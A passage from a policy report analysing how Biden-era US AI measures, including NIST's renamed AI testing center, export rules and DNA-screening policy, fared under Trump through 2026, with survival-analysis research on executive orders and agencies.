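The center's third name came from an order about vocabulary and had little to do with the center itself. In late September, Trump told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for "Artificial Intelligence", and NIST changed the wording of its general AI page as well. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* calls the center industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, the same description that NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)* used in the spring. Lutnick's renaming in 2025, by contrast, had come with a new list of tasks. The center's name is a poor guide to its fortunes, since it stayed the same in June, when officials told the center to stop publishing.

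A more important change became public on 8 November. Officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former government officials described the arrangement and asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the center.

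The Associated Press overstates the center's independence when it calls it an "independent division" of the Department of Commerce. The center belongs to NIST, and a Commerce Secretary could always have overruled or closed it. Informal reporting to the White House still matters, because a formal transfer would have left a document for Congress to examine. If staff report informally, outsiders may never learn who saw a result first or whether anyone asked for changes.

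Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center also objected to the leadership of the new Super Intelligence Force, which includes the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon's technology chief. In his view, the administration treats model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

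Others told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June partly support them, since people with access to the president decided the fate of Anthropic's models. Britain also shows that a testing body can be close to political leaders and still have its findings made public. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and a former official of the country's communications intelligence agency became the institute's interim director in September 2025, as Transformer reports. The institute's findings still appear in the companies' public documents. In Washington, however, officials had restricted publication months before the reports of a closer relationship.

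By early December there was no public sign that the arrangement had brought the center more influence. On 3 December the White House announced dates for carrying out the voluntary accord that six companies had signed in September. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which does not mention the center. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, had already asked the Associated Press what role government testing would play if the companies hired their own evaluators.

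### The four tests in December 2026

| Test | March 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | Yes, as CAISI | Yes, as CAISSI |
| Does it have money and staff? | A working staff, with uncertain resources | $10 million a year plus a temporary loan; some departures; an acting director who also runs NIST |
| Does it do its original task, with access to models? | Testing continued, but access to unreleased models was undocumented | Agreements with five developers and more than 40 evaluations by May; little influence on the largest decisions |
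| Are its results public and independent? | It had published evaluations of Chinese models only | Evaluations of two Chinese models in July; informal reporting to the White House, according to two unnamed former officials |

The center's access to models was better documented in December than in March, but the public was learning less about its results. Two unnamed sources told Transformer in July that testing continued much as it had under Biden. Specialists are usually the first to leave a diminished office, and the center had kept at least one of its best known, Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on model alignment, or making models do what people intend.

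Whether this counts as survival depends on what one wanted from the center. It served officials who wanted the government to see dangerous models before release better than it had in 2024, when only two developers had signed agreements, but it served citizens who wanted to know what the testers had found much worse. A government can keep the part of a bridging measure that one group values and drop the part that matters to another.

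The outcome is closer to conversion, which Mahoney and Thelen predict for such an office, than to formal revision or elimination, which Hacker predicts. Trump's officials could have closed the center at any point in 2026, but they kept it and restricted who could read its work. According to the former officials, they also brought it closer to the White House, which had a use for testers.

### Feuds, rivals and models that can hack

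The center's name and official description stayed the same from March until late September, so they cannot explain why its treatment changed in April, May and June. Other causes fit the dates better, though none fits every event.

The feud with Anthropic is the most natural explanation for Burns's removal, but it explains much less of what followed. The announcement that disappeared in May concerned three of Anthropic's competitors, and the halt to publication applied to assessments of every company's models. Bad relations may have made the June shutdown worse, but the White House official who spoke to Axios insisted that the fight with the Pentagon was unrelated.

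Rivalry between officials explains more. The unnamed people in the Hindustan Times article said some officials were upset with Cairncross because they thought the June order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. The center's absence from Gold Eagle and from a June memorandum's section on AI threats fits that complaint. Cairncross and Bessent had both pushed for more attention to security, but by 18 June Axios was reporting a clash between them as well. This explanation's weakness is its sourcing, because people who lose bureaucratic fights tend to describe their opponents' decisions as power grabs.

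OpenAI sided with the center and called for it to get more resources and responsibilities. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised the testers to reporters. The company stood to benefit, because a civilian office it knew well was less likely than an intelligence agency to delay a release. Its support may have helped keep the center open. But developers mainly need a competent tester and have less reason to fight for the publication of their own models' failures.

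AI models' growing hacking ability best explains the timing. Before Mythos, assessments of frontier models mostly interested researchers and buyers. Once a model could carry out serious attacks, an assessment could justify taking a company's best product off the market, and officials who had ignored the center had reason to want control of the tests. Security and rivalry are therefore hard to separate, because the new models were both a reason for secrecy and something to fight over. But security alone does not explain why officials removed a page that announced three agreements and disclosed no test results.

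NIST's less sensitive AI work had no comparable trouble that summer. In late July, nine days after Fall's resignation, Bennet (2026) reported in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* that the agency was starting to test and compare models for quantum science, genomics and public safety. The program and the center were both part of NIST and were described in similarly neutral terms, but the new tests had no bearing on whether a company could release a frontier model. One program in its first months is thin evidence, but it fits the view that the center attracted the White House's attention because its results could decide whether a model was released.

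## What happened to the other Biden-era AI measures

The reporting requirement and the testing center are only two cases, and several explanations fit each. The Biden administration left at least a dozen other AI measures, from a shared computing program to worldwide export rules. Comparing them can show whether the risk-framed measures fared worse as a group, and whether another feature, such as the duties a measure placed on companies, explains the difference just as well. The comparison cannot explain what happened to any single measure.

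### The coding rule

The rule for classifying the measures uses only what officials had said and done by 20 January 2025, before anyone knew which measures would last. The classifications are this report's own, and no second coder has checked them.

Each measure's purpose is classified as risk-framed, neutral or mixed. The first two terms mean what they did above, except that "risk-framed" now also covers danger from people who misuse AI, and "neutral" also covers supplying infrastructure. A measure is mixed if both aims are prominent, if its name suggests one aim but its work serves the other, or if it mainly addresses some other danger, such as ordinary hacking or chip smuggling.

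Burden also has three values. Some measures bind companies, or people who receive federal money. Others bind only federal agencies, and the rest bind nobody. The table below also gives each measure's legal basis and shows whether the measure came from Executive Order 14110, wholly or in part.

A measure counts as kept if it was still in operation in early December 2026, or if officials had expressly replaced it with one that keeps most of its requirements. It counts as ended if officials cancelled it without such a replacement. All other measures count as unresolved, including proposals that officials neither finished nor withdrew.

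The center counts as mixed, because it had a risk-framed name and did mostly measurement. That choice matters enough to need a recount later.

### Rules that bind companies

The AI Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious of these measures. The Bureau of Industry and Security published it on 15 January 2025 as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has dealt with public comments. The rule would have required companies to get licenses to export advanced chips to most of the world, on terms that varied by destination. It also added a control on exporting the weights of the most advanced models. Most of the requirements were to start on 15 May.

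Two days before that date, the Department of Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". A press release cannot repeal a regulation, and a year later the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the episode in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Commerce argued that it had only begun to rescind the rule, and GAO agreed that the rescission was not yet final. (One version of the press release said that Commerce had "announced" the rescission, and the other said that it had "initiated" it.) But GAO found that the instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress, because it changed the obligations of every exporter at once.

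The rule thus stayed on the books for eighteen months after it had stopped working in practice. The law firm Pillsbury still advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it, because the government has five years to bring a case. In February 2026 the bureau sent the White House a final rule for review that would have rescinded parts of the Diffusion Rule, but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The Diffusion Rule formally ended on 19 November 2026, but the bureau kept two parts of it: an exception that helps chip manufacturers and the worldwide reach of a control on foreign-made chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

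The document that ended the Diffusion Rule also imposed heavy new duties. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The bureau also added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. One law-firm analysis is titled *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The control on model weights, the part of the Diffusion Rule that dealt most directly with frontier models, did not return.

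The day after the Diffusion Rule appeared, the bureau published a less prominent measure that fared better, the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. As Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) describes, chip factories and the firms that package and test chips must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted unless an approved designer or other evidence shows otherwise. They must also vet customers and file reports. Trump's officials kept the rule, and in November 2026 they tightened it by narrowing the ways a factory can overcome the presumption.

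In January 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would require cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models, as Biden had requested, and to verify their foreign customers' identities. According to Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024), the proposal carried out parts of both Biden's AI order and an order of January 2021. Trump had signed that earlier order on his last full day in office. If presidents protect what they started, this proposal should have been safer than most of Biden's measures, yet it made no visible progress. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on text collected in March 2025, lists it as not enacted.

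The export rules do some of what the 2024 proposal would have done. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that under the November 2026 rule, the bureau expects exporters to keep records of how foreign data centers check their customers, including who owns them. But these checks look for Chinese ownership, whereas the 2024 proposal would have covered foreign customers in general and drawn attention to what they were training.

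The last measure in this group concerns synthetic DNA. Specialist suppliers that make custom DNA for laboratories can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. Federal guidance had recommended this screening since 2010. Biden went further in his AI order because he feared that AI could help people design pathogens. The White House science office published the resulting framework in April 2024. It required anyone with federal money for life sciences research to buy only from suppliers that screen, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the federal health-preparedness agency. The forum post *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening* adds that suppliers had to attest that they reported suspicious orders and kept records.

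On 5 May 2025 Trump ordered his officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than a year later, the Congressional Research Service could not determine whether they had done so, Legis1 reported. (Legis1 mistakenly attributes the May 2025 order to the Biden administration.) In September 2026 ASPR's page still carried a promise of an update once the new framework was available.

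AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* holds that Trump's order accelerated the movement toward screening. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), a paper RAND lists among its external publications, concludes that the order countermanded the funding requirement and left the path forward uncertain. AEI is probably right about what the administration intended. Trump called his order "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research", and two months later his AI Action Plan recommended that federally funded institutions use suppliers that screen. The paper is more convincing about what happened afterwards.

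The framework fits poorly with the idea that broad support keeps a measure in force. In June 2026, heads of major AI companies, AI skeptics, biologists and former White House officials signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening. GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* describes this as a rare point of consensus. Few AI measures have a better claim to be called bridging. No prominent group wanted screening to lapse, but officials missed their deadline and the requirement's status remained unresolved.

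### Instructions to federal agencies

In March 2024 the White House budget office issued M-24-10, a memorandum on federal agencies' own use of AI. Its full title mentions governance, innovation and risk management, so its framing counts as mixed. In April 2025 Trump's budget director rescinded it and replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025).

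Most of the requirements survived the replacement. Every agency must still have a chief AI officer, and all except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies must publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. Before an agency deploys "high-impact" AI, meaning a system whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, it must test the system and write an impact assessment. It must stop using a system that does not comply. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement, but the agency must then publish a summary of the waiver and the reason for it.

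The tone of OMB's AI guidance changed more than its requirements. The White House now wanted chief AI officers to be "change agents and AI advocates", according to a fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* lists faster adoption and a preference for American products among the main differences. Still, Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes the guidance as similar to Biden's, and Mintz's *OMB Issues New Guidance* (2025) notes that safeguards for civil rights and privacy remained.

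Two features of M-25-21 help explain this. Congress had required such a memorandum in the AI in Government Act of 2020, so the budget director could rewrite the policy but could not go without one. Vought also cited Executive Order 13960, which Trump had signed in December 2020 and which set principles for trustworthy AI in government. The wording explains less, since Vought kept the phrase "minimum risk management practices" and told agencies to prioritize AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient" two months before Lutnick took "safety" out of the institute's name.

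Biden signed a cybersecurity order on 16 January 2025, four days before he left office. Trump amended it in June with a long list of passages to strike or replace (Federal Register, 2025). He shortened the section on AI but kept its title, "Promoting Security with and in Artificial Intelligence". Agencies still had to open their cyber defense data sets to academic researchers where feasible, and to handle flaws in AI software through the same channels as other vulnerabilities.

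Trump struck some parts of this order and kept others. He struck provisions that would have required software vendors to prove to the government that they follow secure practices. Because the order's framing was the same throughout, this fits the explanation that he cut provisions for the burden they placed on companies. But he did not remove every such duty, since he kept a plan to require vendors of internet-connected consumer products to put a security label on anything they sell to the government.

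The order on AI infrastructure was the more neutral of the two but, unlike the other, it did not last. On 14 January 2025, Biden told the Departments of Defense and Energy to find federal land that companies could lease for AI data centers. Those companies would have had to match their electricity use with clean power. The order's title referred to American leadership in AI, which was also Trump's declared aim, but he revoked the order on 23 July 2025 in one of his own on speeding up data center permits. Trump also wanted data centers on federal land, but without Biden's conditions. Under the coding rule, the measure counts as ended because the new order kept its central idea but dropped much of the rest.

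The October 2024 national security memorandum is the hardest of these measures to classify, and it counts as unresolved because it is unclear how much of it still applies. In it, Biden told defense and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to guard against its dangers. Trump left it off the list of documents he revoked on his first day, but in the same order he told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memorandums. The TRAINS taskforce, which grew out of the memorandum, continued. In June 2026 Trump gave the same agencies his own memorandum on adopting advanced models, which overlaps with Biden's.

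### Programs and bodies that companies could ignore

The National AI Research Resource gives researchers time on powerful computers, along with data, models and training. University scientists often cannot afford the machines that AI companies use. Biden told the National Science Foundation (NSF) in his 2023 order to start a pilot, which opened in January 2024 with computing from federal agencies and companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI.

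The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive (2026), but NSF made it a long-term program. In September 2026 NSF announced a permanent operations center and reported that the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects. When NSF invited bids for the center, it presented the center as a recommendation of Trump's AI Action Plan. Like the testing center, the program has been endorsed by a second president and has supporters who want Congress to write it into law.

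NSF's new award is $35 million over five years, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026), which will run the operations center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. That is $7 million a year, and it pays for coordination and support rather than computers. The federal task force that designed the resource had recommended $2.6 billion over six years. The program passes the tests of existence, staff and purpose, but it operates at a fraction of the planned scale and depends on its partners' contributions.

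NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, before Biden's order and after Congress had asked for one in the National AI Initiative Act. Organizations use it voluntarily to find, measure and reduce the risks of their AI systems. Although the framework has "risk" in its title, Trump's officials did not ask NIST to remove that word. In the Action Plan, they recommended that NIST revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. They objected to particular subjects, which suggests that drafters should worry less about whether a measure mentions risk than about which other causes it mentions.

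The Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board did not survive. Biden's order called for the board, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in April 2024 to advise on AI in power grids, transport and other critical infrastructure. Its members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft. In a memo dated 20 January 2025, the department's acting secretary ended all memberships of its advisory committees, giving the misuse of resources as a reason. Bodies that dealt with telecommunications and cyberattacks also lost their members. The AI board's alarming name may have hurt it, but the memo covered every advisory committee regardless of name.

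The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) also began with a risk-framed purpose, saying in its founding statement of November 2024 that its members "aim to advance AI safety" and help governments understand the risks of advanced systems. The members are nine countries and the European Union. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they dropped "safety" from the network's name and made Britain the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

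The United States was still a member when the network met in Seoul in the summer of 2026 and completed its first guide to good practice, which covers topics such as choosing benchmarks and making results comparable. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the guide builds on NIST's draft guidance, so American work still shaped it. The three accompanying essays came from the institutes of Singapore, Canada and France. The Canadian institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible, withholding only details that could help someone cause harm, whereas officials in Washington had just told the American center to stop publishing its assessments.

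### Fourteen measures side by side

| Measure | Purpose | Burden | Legal basis | From Order 14110? | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting requirement | Risk | Companies | Executive order, using a 1950 statute | Yes | Ended |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Risk | Companies | Interim final rule | No | Ended: unenforced from May 2025, mostly rescinded in November 2026 |
| Foundry Due Diligence Rule | Mixed | Companies | Interim final rule | No | Kept and tightened |
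| Cloud customer identification | Risk | Companies | Proposed rule | Partly | Unresolved; some checks returned in export rules |
| DNA-synthesis screening | Risk | Companies and funded researchers | Funding condition | Yes | Unresolved; replacement overdue |
| Agency use of AI (M-24-10) | Mixed | Agencies | Budget office memorandum that a statute requires | Yes | Kept in substance as M-25-21 |
| Cybersecurity order | Mixed | Mainly agencies | Executive order | No | Kept, with a shorter AI section |
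| AI infrastructure order | Neutral | Mainly agencies | Executive order | No | Ended; leasing of federal land continued |
| National security memorandum | Mixed | Agencies | Presidential memorandum | Yes | Unresolved |
| Research resource pilot | Neutral | None | NSF program | Yes | Kept and made long-term |
| AI Risk Management Framework | Risk | None | Voluntary guidance that a statute requires | No | Kept, with revisions recommended |
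| Homeland Security AI board | Risk | None | Advisory committee | Yes | Ended |
| International network of institutes | Risk | None | Agreement among governments | No | Kept under a new name |
| The center | Mixed | None | Department's decision | Partly | Kept under new names, with less published |

Seven of the fourteen measures count as kept, four as ended and three as unresolved. Sorting them by purpose shows a different pattern than sorting them by burden.

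| | Measures | Kept | Ended | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-framed | 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Mixed | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Neutral | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bind companies | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bind agencies | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bind nobody | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Two of the seven risk-framed measures survived, compared with five of the seven neutral or mixed ones. Most of that difference comes from the mixed measures. Only two measures were purely neutral, and Trump revoked one of them.

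The result also depends on how the center is classified. If it counts as risk-framed because of its name, three of eight risk-framed measures and one of two neutral ones survived, a gap of about 13 percentage points. If it counts as neutral because of its work, two of seven risk-framed measures and two of three neutral ones survived, and the gap roughly triples to 38 points. The count by burden stays the same, since the center imposed no duties under either label.

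A second judgment call affects the result nearly as much. A coder who saw the leasing of federal land as the main part of Biden's infrastructure order would count that order as kept. If the center were also coded as neutral, all three neutral measures would have survived, and the argument for neutral wording would look far stronger than it does in the table.

### Why the counts cannot settle the cause

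The effects of purpose and burden are hard to separate here, because four of the five measures that bound companies were risk-framed and none was neutral. Among the risk-framed measures, none of the four that bound companies survived intact, while two of the three that bound nobody did. Those two, the Risk Management Framework and the international network, show that a risk-framed purpose was not enough on its own to end a measure.

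This evidence does not establish that burden matters more than framing. Trump's own officials wrote the November 2026 export rule, which placed large duties on companies, and they accept heavy burdens when the aim is to keep computing power from China. Some of the apparent effect of burden may therefore come from a third variable, whether a measure is directed at a foreign rival. The table has too few cases to test all three variables at once.

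Fourteen measures are too few to rule out chance as the explanation for the patterns in framing or burden. If the seven survivals had fallen at random, a split at least as uneven as two to five between risk-framed measures and the others would occur about 29 percent of the time. For burden, a split at least as uneven as one to four between measures that bound companies and measures that bound nobody would occur about 21 percent of the time.

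These calculations are also too generous because they treat the measures as independent. With one signature, Trump revoked the reporting requirement and the common source of the screening framework, the research pilot and several other measures. The acting secretary of Homeland Security dissolved the AI board as part of a department-wide sweep. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security rescinded one rule and tightened another in a single document. The fourteen rows may represent only six or seven separate decisions.

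Whether a measure came from Biden's order does not predict its survival much better. Three of the eight measures that came wholly or partly from the order survived, against four of the six others. Legal form offers a more suggestive pattern. Congress had told officials to produce two of these measures, the Risk Management Framework and the memorandum on agencies' use of AI. Both lasted, though Trump's officials rewrote the memorandum and wanted changes to the framework. Two cases prove little, but they fit what one would expect from the law.

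The outcomes are also still changing. In October 2026, the Diffusion Rule was still formally in effect. The bureau is taking comments on its replacement until 19 January 2027 and may change it. Officials could publish the overdue framework for DNA screening at any time, and the research resource's operations center has existed for only a few months.

### Two closer comparisons

The measures in the full table differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of framing, so it helps to compare pairs that officials framed differently but that impose the same burden and, as far as possible, have the same origin. Two pairs come closest to meeting these criteria.

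The same bureau issued the AI Diffusion Rule and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule a day apart in the last week of Biden's presidency, in the same legal form and under the same export powers. Both required companies to obtain licenses, vet customers and keep records. The Diffusion Rule was a plan to control the spread of advanced AI worldwide, including the models themselves, while the Foundry Rule looked like a technical repair to existing chip controls. Trump's officials abandoned the Diffusion Rule and strengthened the Foundry Rule, and since both came from the Biden administration, their origin cannot explain the difference.

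This outcome appears to fit the argument for less alarming wording, but the size of the burden is the likelier explanation. The two measures impose the same kind of burden, but the Diffusion Rule covered far more countries and sales, and Morrison Foerster recalls protests from industry and from American partners and allies. When Commerce explained why it would not enforce the rule, it cited innovation and American dominance and did not complain that Biden had exaggerated the dangers of AI. The replacement is also framed around threats, since its stated purpose is to stop foreign actors from using American computing power against national security.

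The second pair is the Homeland Security AI board and the research resource pilot. Both came directly from Executive Order 14110, began work in early 2024, involved prominent AI firms, and required nothing of companies. The board had "safety" in its name and advised on preventing harm, while the pilot offered computing time. The department ended the board within hours of the change of president, but NSF made the pilot permanent.

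The difference in burden here is close to zero, but the two measures differed in what they gave people. More than 800 research projects had used the pilot, and universities in many states stood to lose if it closed, while the board's members lost only an occasional meeting. The board also belonged to a department that was ending all its advisory committees, whereas NSF was not abolishing its computing programs. The result also depends on which measures are paired, as much as it depended on the choice of label for the center. If the AI Risk Management Framework, which also imposed no burden and had a risk-framed title, replaces the board in the comparison, both measures survive.

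## Statistical studies of how long executive orders, agencies and programs last

Fourteen measures and one change of president are too little evidence to separate the effect of wording from the effects of legal form and burden. Political scientists have followed about 6,500 executive orders, more than 400 federal agencies and about 2,000 federal programs through many changes of president and Congress, and compared those that ended with those that lasted.

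### Hazards and hazard ratios

Researchers cannot measure how long executive orders, agencies and programs last by simply averaging their lifetimes, because many have not ended when the study does. If a study ends in 1997, an agency that opened in 1990 and is still open can only be recorded as lasting at least seven years. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to compare treatments, handles this by estimating the hazard for each period, which is the chance that something still in place at the start of the period ends during it.

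Even a small yearly hazard, the chance that a surviving office ends in a given year, can end many offices over time. At a hazard of 5 percent, about 90 percent of offices remain after two years and 66 percent (0.95^8) after eight. At 10 percent, 43 percent (0.90^8) remain after eight years.

A hazard ratio compares the hazards of two groups, which here gives 10 divided by 5, or 2. By the eighth year, the second group has lost 1.7 times as many offices as the first (57 versus 34), even though its hazard is twice as high. The ratio also doesn't show how large the original risk was. Doubling a hazard of 1 percent still leaves a 98 percent chance of lasting the year.

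Many of these studies use the Cox model, which estimates a separate ratio for each feature of an agency or its surroundings:

hazard = baseline hazard at that age × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + ...)

Each x stands for a feature, such as whether the president belongs to the other party (1 if yes, 0 if no). Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of b gives the hazard ratio for that feature, with the others held constant.

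### Executive orders

*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower, 2017) applied survival analysis to executive orders issued from 1937 to 2013 and found that presidents were more likely to revoke orders from predecessors they disagreed with. Orders lasted longer if they concerned foreign policy, cited a recently passed statute, or were issued while the opposing party controlled Congress. A later manuscript, *Between Two Fires*, attributes this to their less controversial content.

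Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, corrected Thrower's data and extended them to January 2021. Their supplement lists the problems they found. The original data credited 65 revocations to the wrong president, because a new president sometimes takes office partway through a year. A single order Ronald Reagan signed in 1986 revoked more than 360 others, about 23 percent of all the revocations. His White House described the revoked orders as "obsolete or inactive".

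Thrower's model gave much the same results on the corrected data. But adding or removing control variables could make each main effect positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero. The effect of disagreement between presidents was the most robust. The instability arises partly because the model counts one decision by Reagan as more than 360 separate pieces of evidence. Anyone who extends the data to 2025 will have the same problem with the list of orders and memoranda that Trump revoked on his first day.

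Lowande and Poznansky measured whether a president revoked an order during the next full presidential term. The chance of revocation averaged 11 percent. It was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the original president's party had controlled Congress when he signed the order.

The chance was 6.6 points lower for orders whose results are hard to undo. These orders release, move, alter or set aside government property or staff. If a president leases public land for oil drilling, for example, a successor can stop further leases but cannot restore the oil already extracted. Orders that create a commission or call for recommendations do not count, even if they later lead to something irreversible.

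Presidents never revoked 74 percent of the orders. Most of the orders they did revoke came from their own party, and 29 percent of revoked orders were revoked by the president who had signed them. Much revocation is therefore routine maintenance, and the total number of revoked orders is a poor measure of hostility between parties.

*Between Two Fires* covers 2,951 orders issued between 1955 and 2013. Presidents revoked about a third of them, although an order's chance of being revoked in an average year was only 1.1 percent. Long orders and orders on prominent subjects were more likely to change.

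### Agencies and programs

Scholars used to think that federal agencies almost never died. Herbert Kaufman compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those of 1973 and found only 27 terminations. But as Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, pointed out, the comparison leaves out every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. Lewis used the government's official manual to follow 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of that period 251 had closed, or 59 percent, the share given in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. (Lewis's article prints 62 percent, which does not match his own count.)

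A president from the other party raised an agency's hazard of closing by about 67 percent. The hazard was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress, and it more than tripled when complete control of the government passed from one party to the other. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action.

These ratios don't show the absolute risk of closure under a president from the opposite party to an agency's founder. Lewis recorded 251 closures in 6,477 agency-years, or about 3.9 percent a year, and such presidents were in office for about 46 percent of those years. If nothing else differed, a ratio of 1.67 would imply that about 3 percent of agencies close each year under a president from the founder's party and 5 percent under one from the other party. Over a four-year term, that comes to about 11 percent and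 18 percent, so most agencies would survive a term under the other party.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, excluded the temporary agencies and reanalyzed the remaining 398. They also separated kinds of executive action that Lewis had combined. The table gives their estimates as hazard ratios and shows what would happen over eight years if agencies created by executive order faced an illustrative hazard of 10 percent a year.

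| How the agency began | Hazard ratio | Ended after eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | 1 | 57% |
| Order of a department | 0.68 | 43% |
| Reorganization plan sent to Congress | 0.43 | 30% |
| Statute | 0.35 | 25% |

The hazard ratio for agencies created by departmental order is uncertain. Its margin of error runs from about half the hazard of an agency created by executive order to almost the same hazard, and another model in the study shows no statistically significant difference. The advantage of agencies created by statute is much clearer.

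Carpenter and Lewis also explain why age matters. In their model, politicians learn about an agency from rare and costly events, such as a scandal or a public failure. Apart from a starting value, they keep track of

excess losses = losses so far − losses expected from an average agency of that age

and close the agency when this figure passes the cost of closing it plus the value of waiting to learn more. Waiting has value because it is hard to recreate an agency after closing it. A new agency has had little time to fail, so its hazard is low. The hazard then rises as politicians discover the bad agencies, and falls once most of the remaining ones have proved acceptable. In the data it peaked about five years after an agency began, though a year-by-year test could not tell the fifth year from the second.

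The model also predicts that politicians will close fewer agencies when money is short, because closing an agency has costs, such as severance pay and making new arrangements for its work. Agencies did last longer in years with large deficits, even though politicians usually justify closures as a way to save money.

Lewis's 2003 book, *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design*, examined agencies that Congress had insulated from the president, for example by giving their leaders fixed terms. Carpenter and Lewis report his finding that some of these agencies last longer than agencies without such protection. In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004), Lewis warns that if the longest-lived agencies are also the hardest for presidents to direct, presidents may lose the ability to manage the executive branch.

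Closing an agency often leaves its programs running elsewhere, so Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) studied programs directly. According to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, they examined all 2,059 federal programs established between 1971 and 2003 and found high rates of cuts, alterations and eliminations. These changes came faster when control of Congress changed parties, and eliminations spiked in Reagan's first year. A statute therefore makes a program safer from a president acting alone, but a new majority in Congress can still change or end it.

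### When a renamed agency counts as dead

Lewis counted an agency as dead if the government eliminated it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. Carpenter and Lewis required changes in name, functions, and personnel and organization to count an agency as dead. The AI Safety Institute survived by either rule in June 2025, when Lutnick renamed it and changed some of its functions but left it inside NIST.

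Lewis counted an agency as new if it had a new name and functions different from those of any earlier agency. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation arguably meets both conditions, so the same event could add a birth to the data without adding a death. Lewis counted the National Archives and Records Service as new in 1949, although it kept much of the character of an older archives agency. He did not count the Social Security Administration as new when it became independent in 1994, because its name stayed the same.

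An agency can also be recorded as terminated when the government merges it with others to strengthen their work. When the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration, it ended four separate law enforcement agencies, but not because it wanted less drug enforcement. Carpenter and Lewis considered whether such mergers could explain their result on deficits and concluded that they probably did not.

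These choices bear on the argument for neutral wording. Suppose officials save an office by removing an alarming word from its name. A researcher who ignores name changes would count it as a risk-framed body that survived, while one who treats a new name as a death would count it as one that fell. Recording name changes as a separate outcome would keep this choice from determining the result.

The agency studies also measure only formal survival. Carpenter and Lewis acknowledge that politicians can effectively end an agency by cutting its budget, but they consider this rare and often a prelude to closure. They give no figures to support that judgment. Their data would still count a testing office that had stopped publishing as surviving.

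Executive orders raise a similar problem. Lowande and Poznansky note that presidents choose freely among words such as "revoke", "supersede" and "nullify", and sometimes use them interchangeably. *Between Two Fires* instead examines the text of superseding orders and finds that 39 percent made no substantive change. Of the rest, slightly fewer than half amounted to revocations. An official label can also overstate the change. Trump's budget director rescinded Biden's memorandum on agencies' use of AI but kept most of its requirements, which a count of formal rescissions would miss.

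### Legal form, founding president and the missing measure of wording

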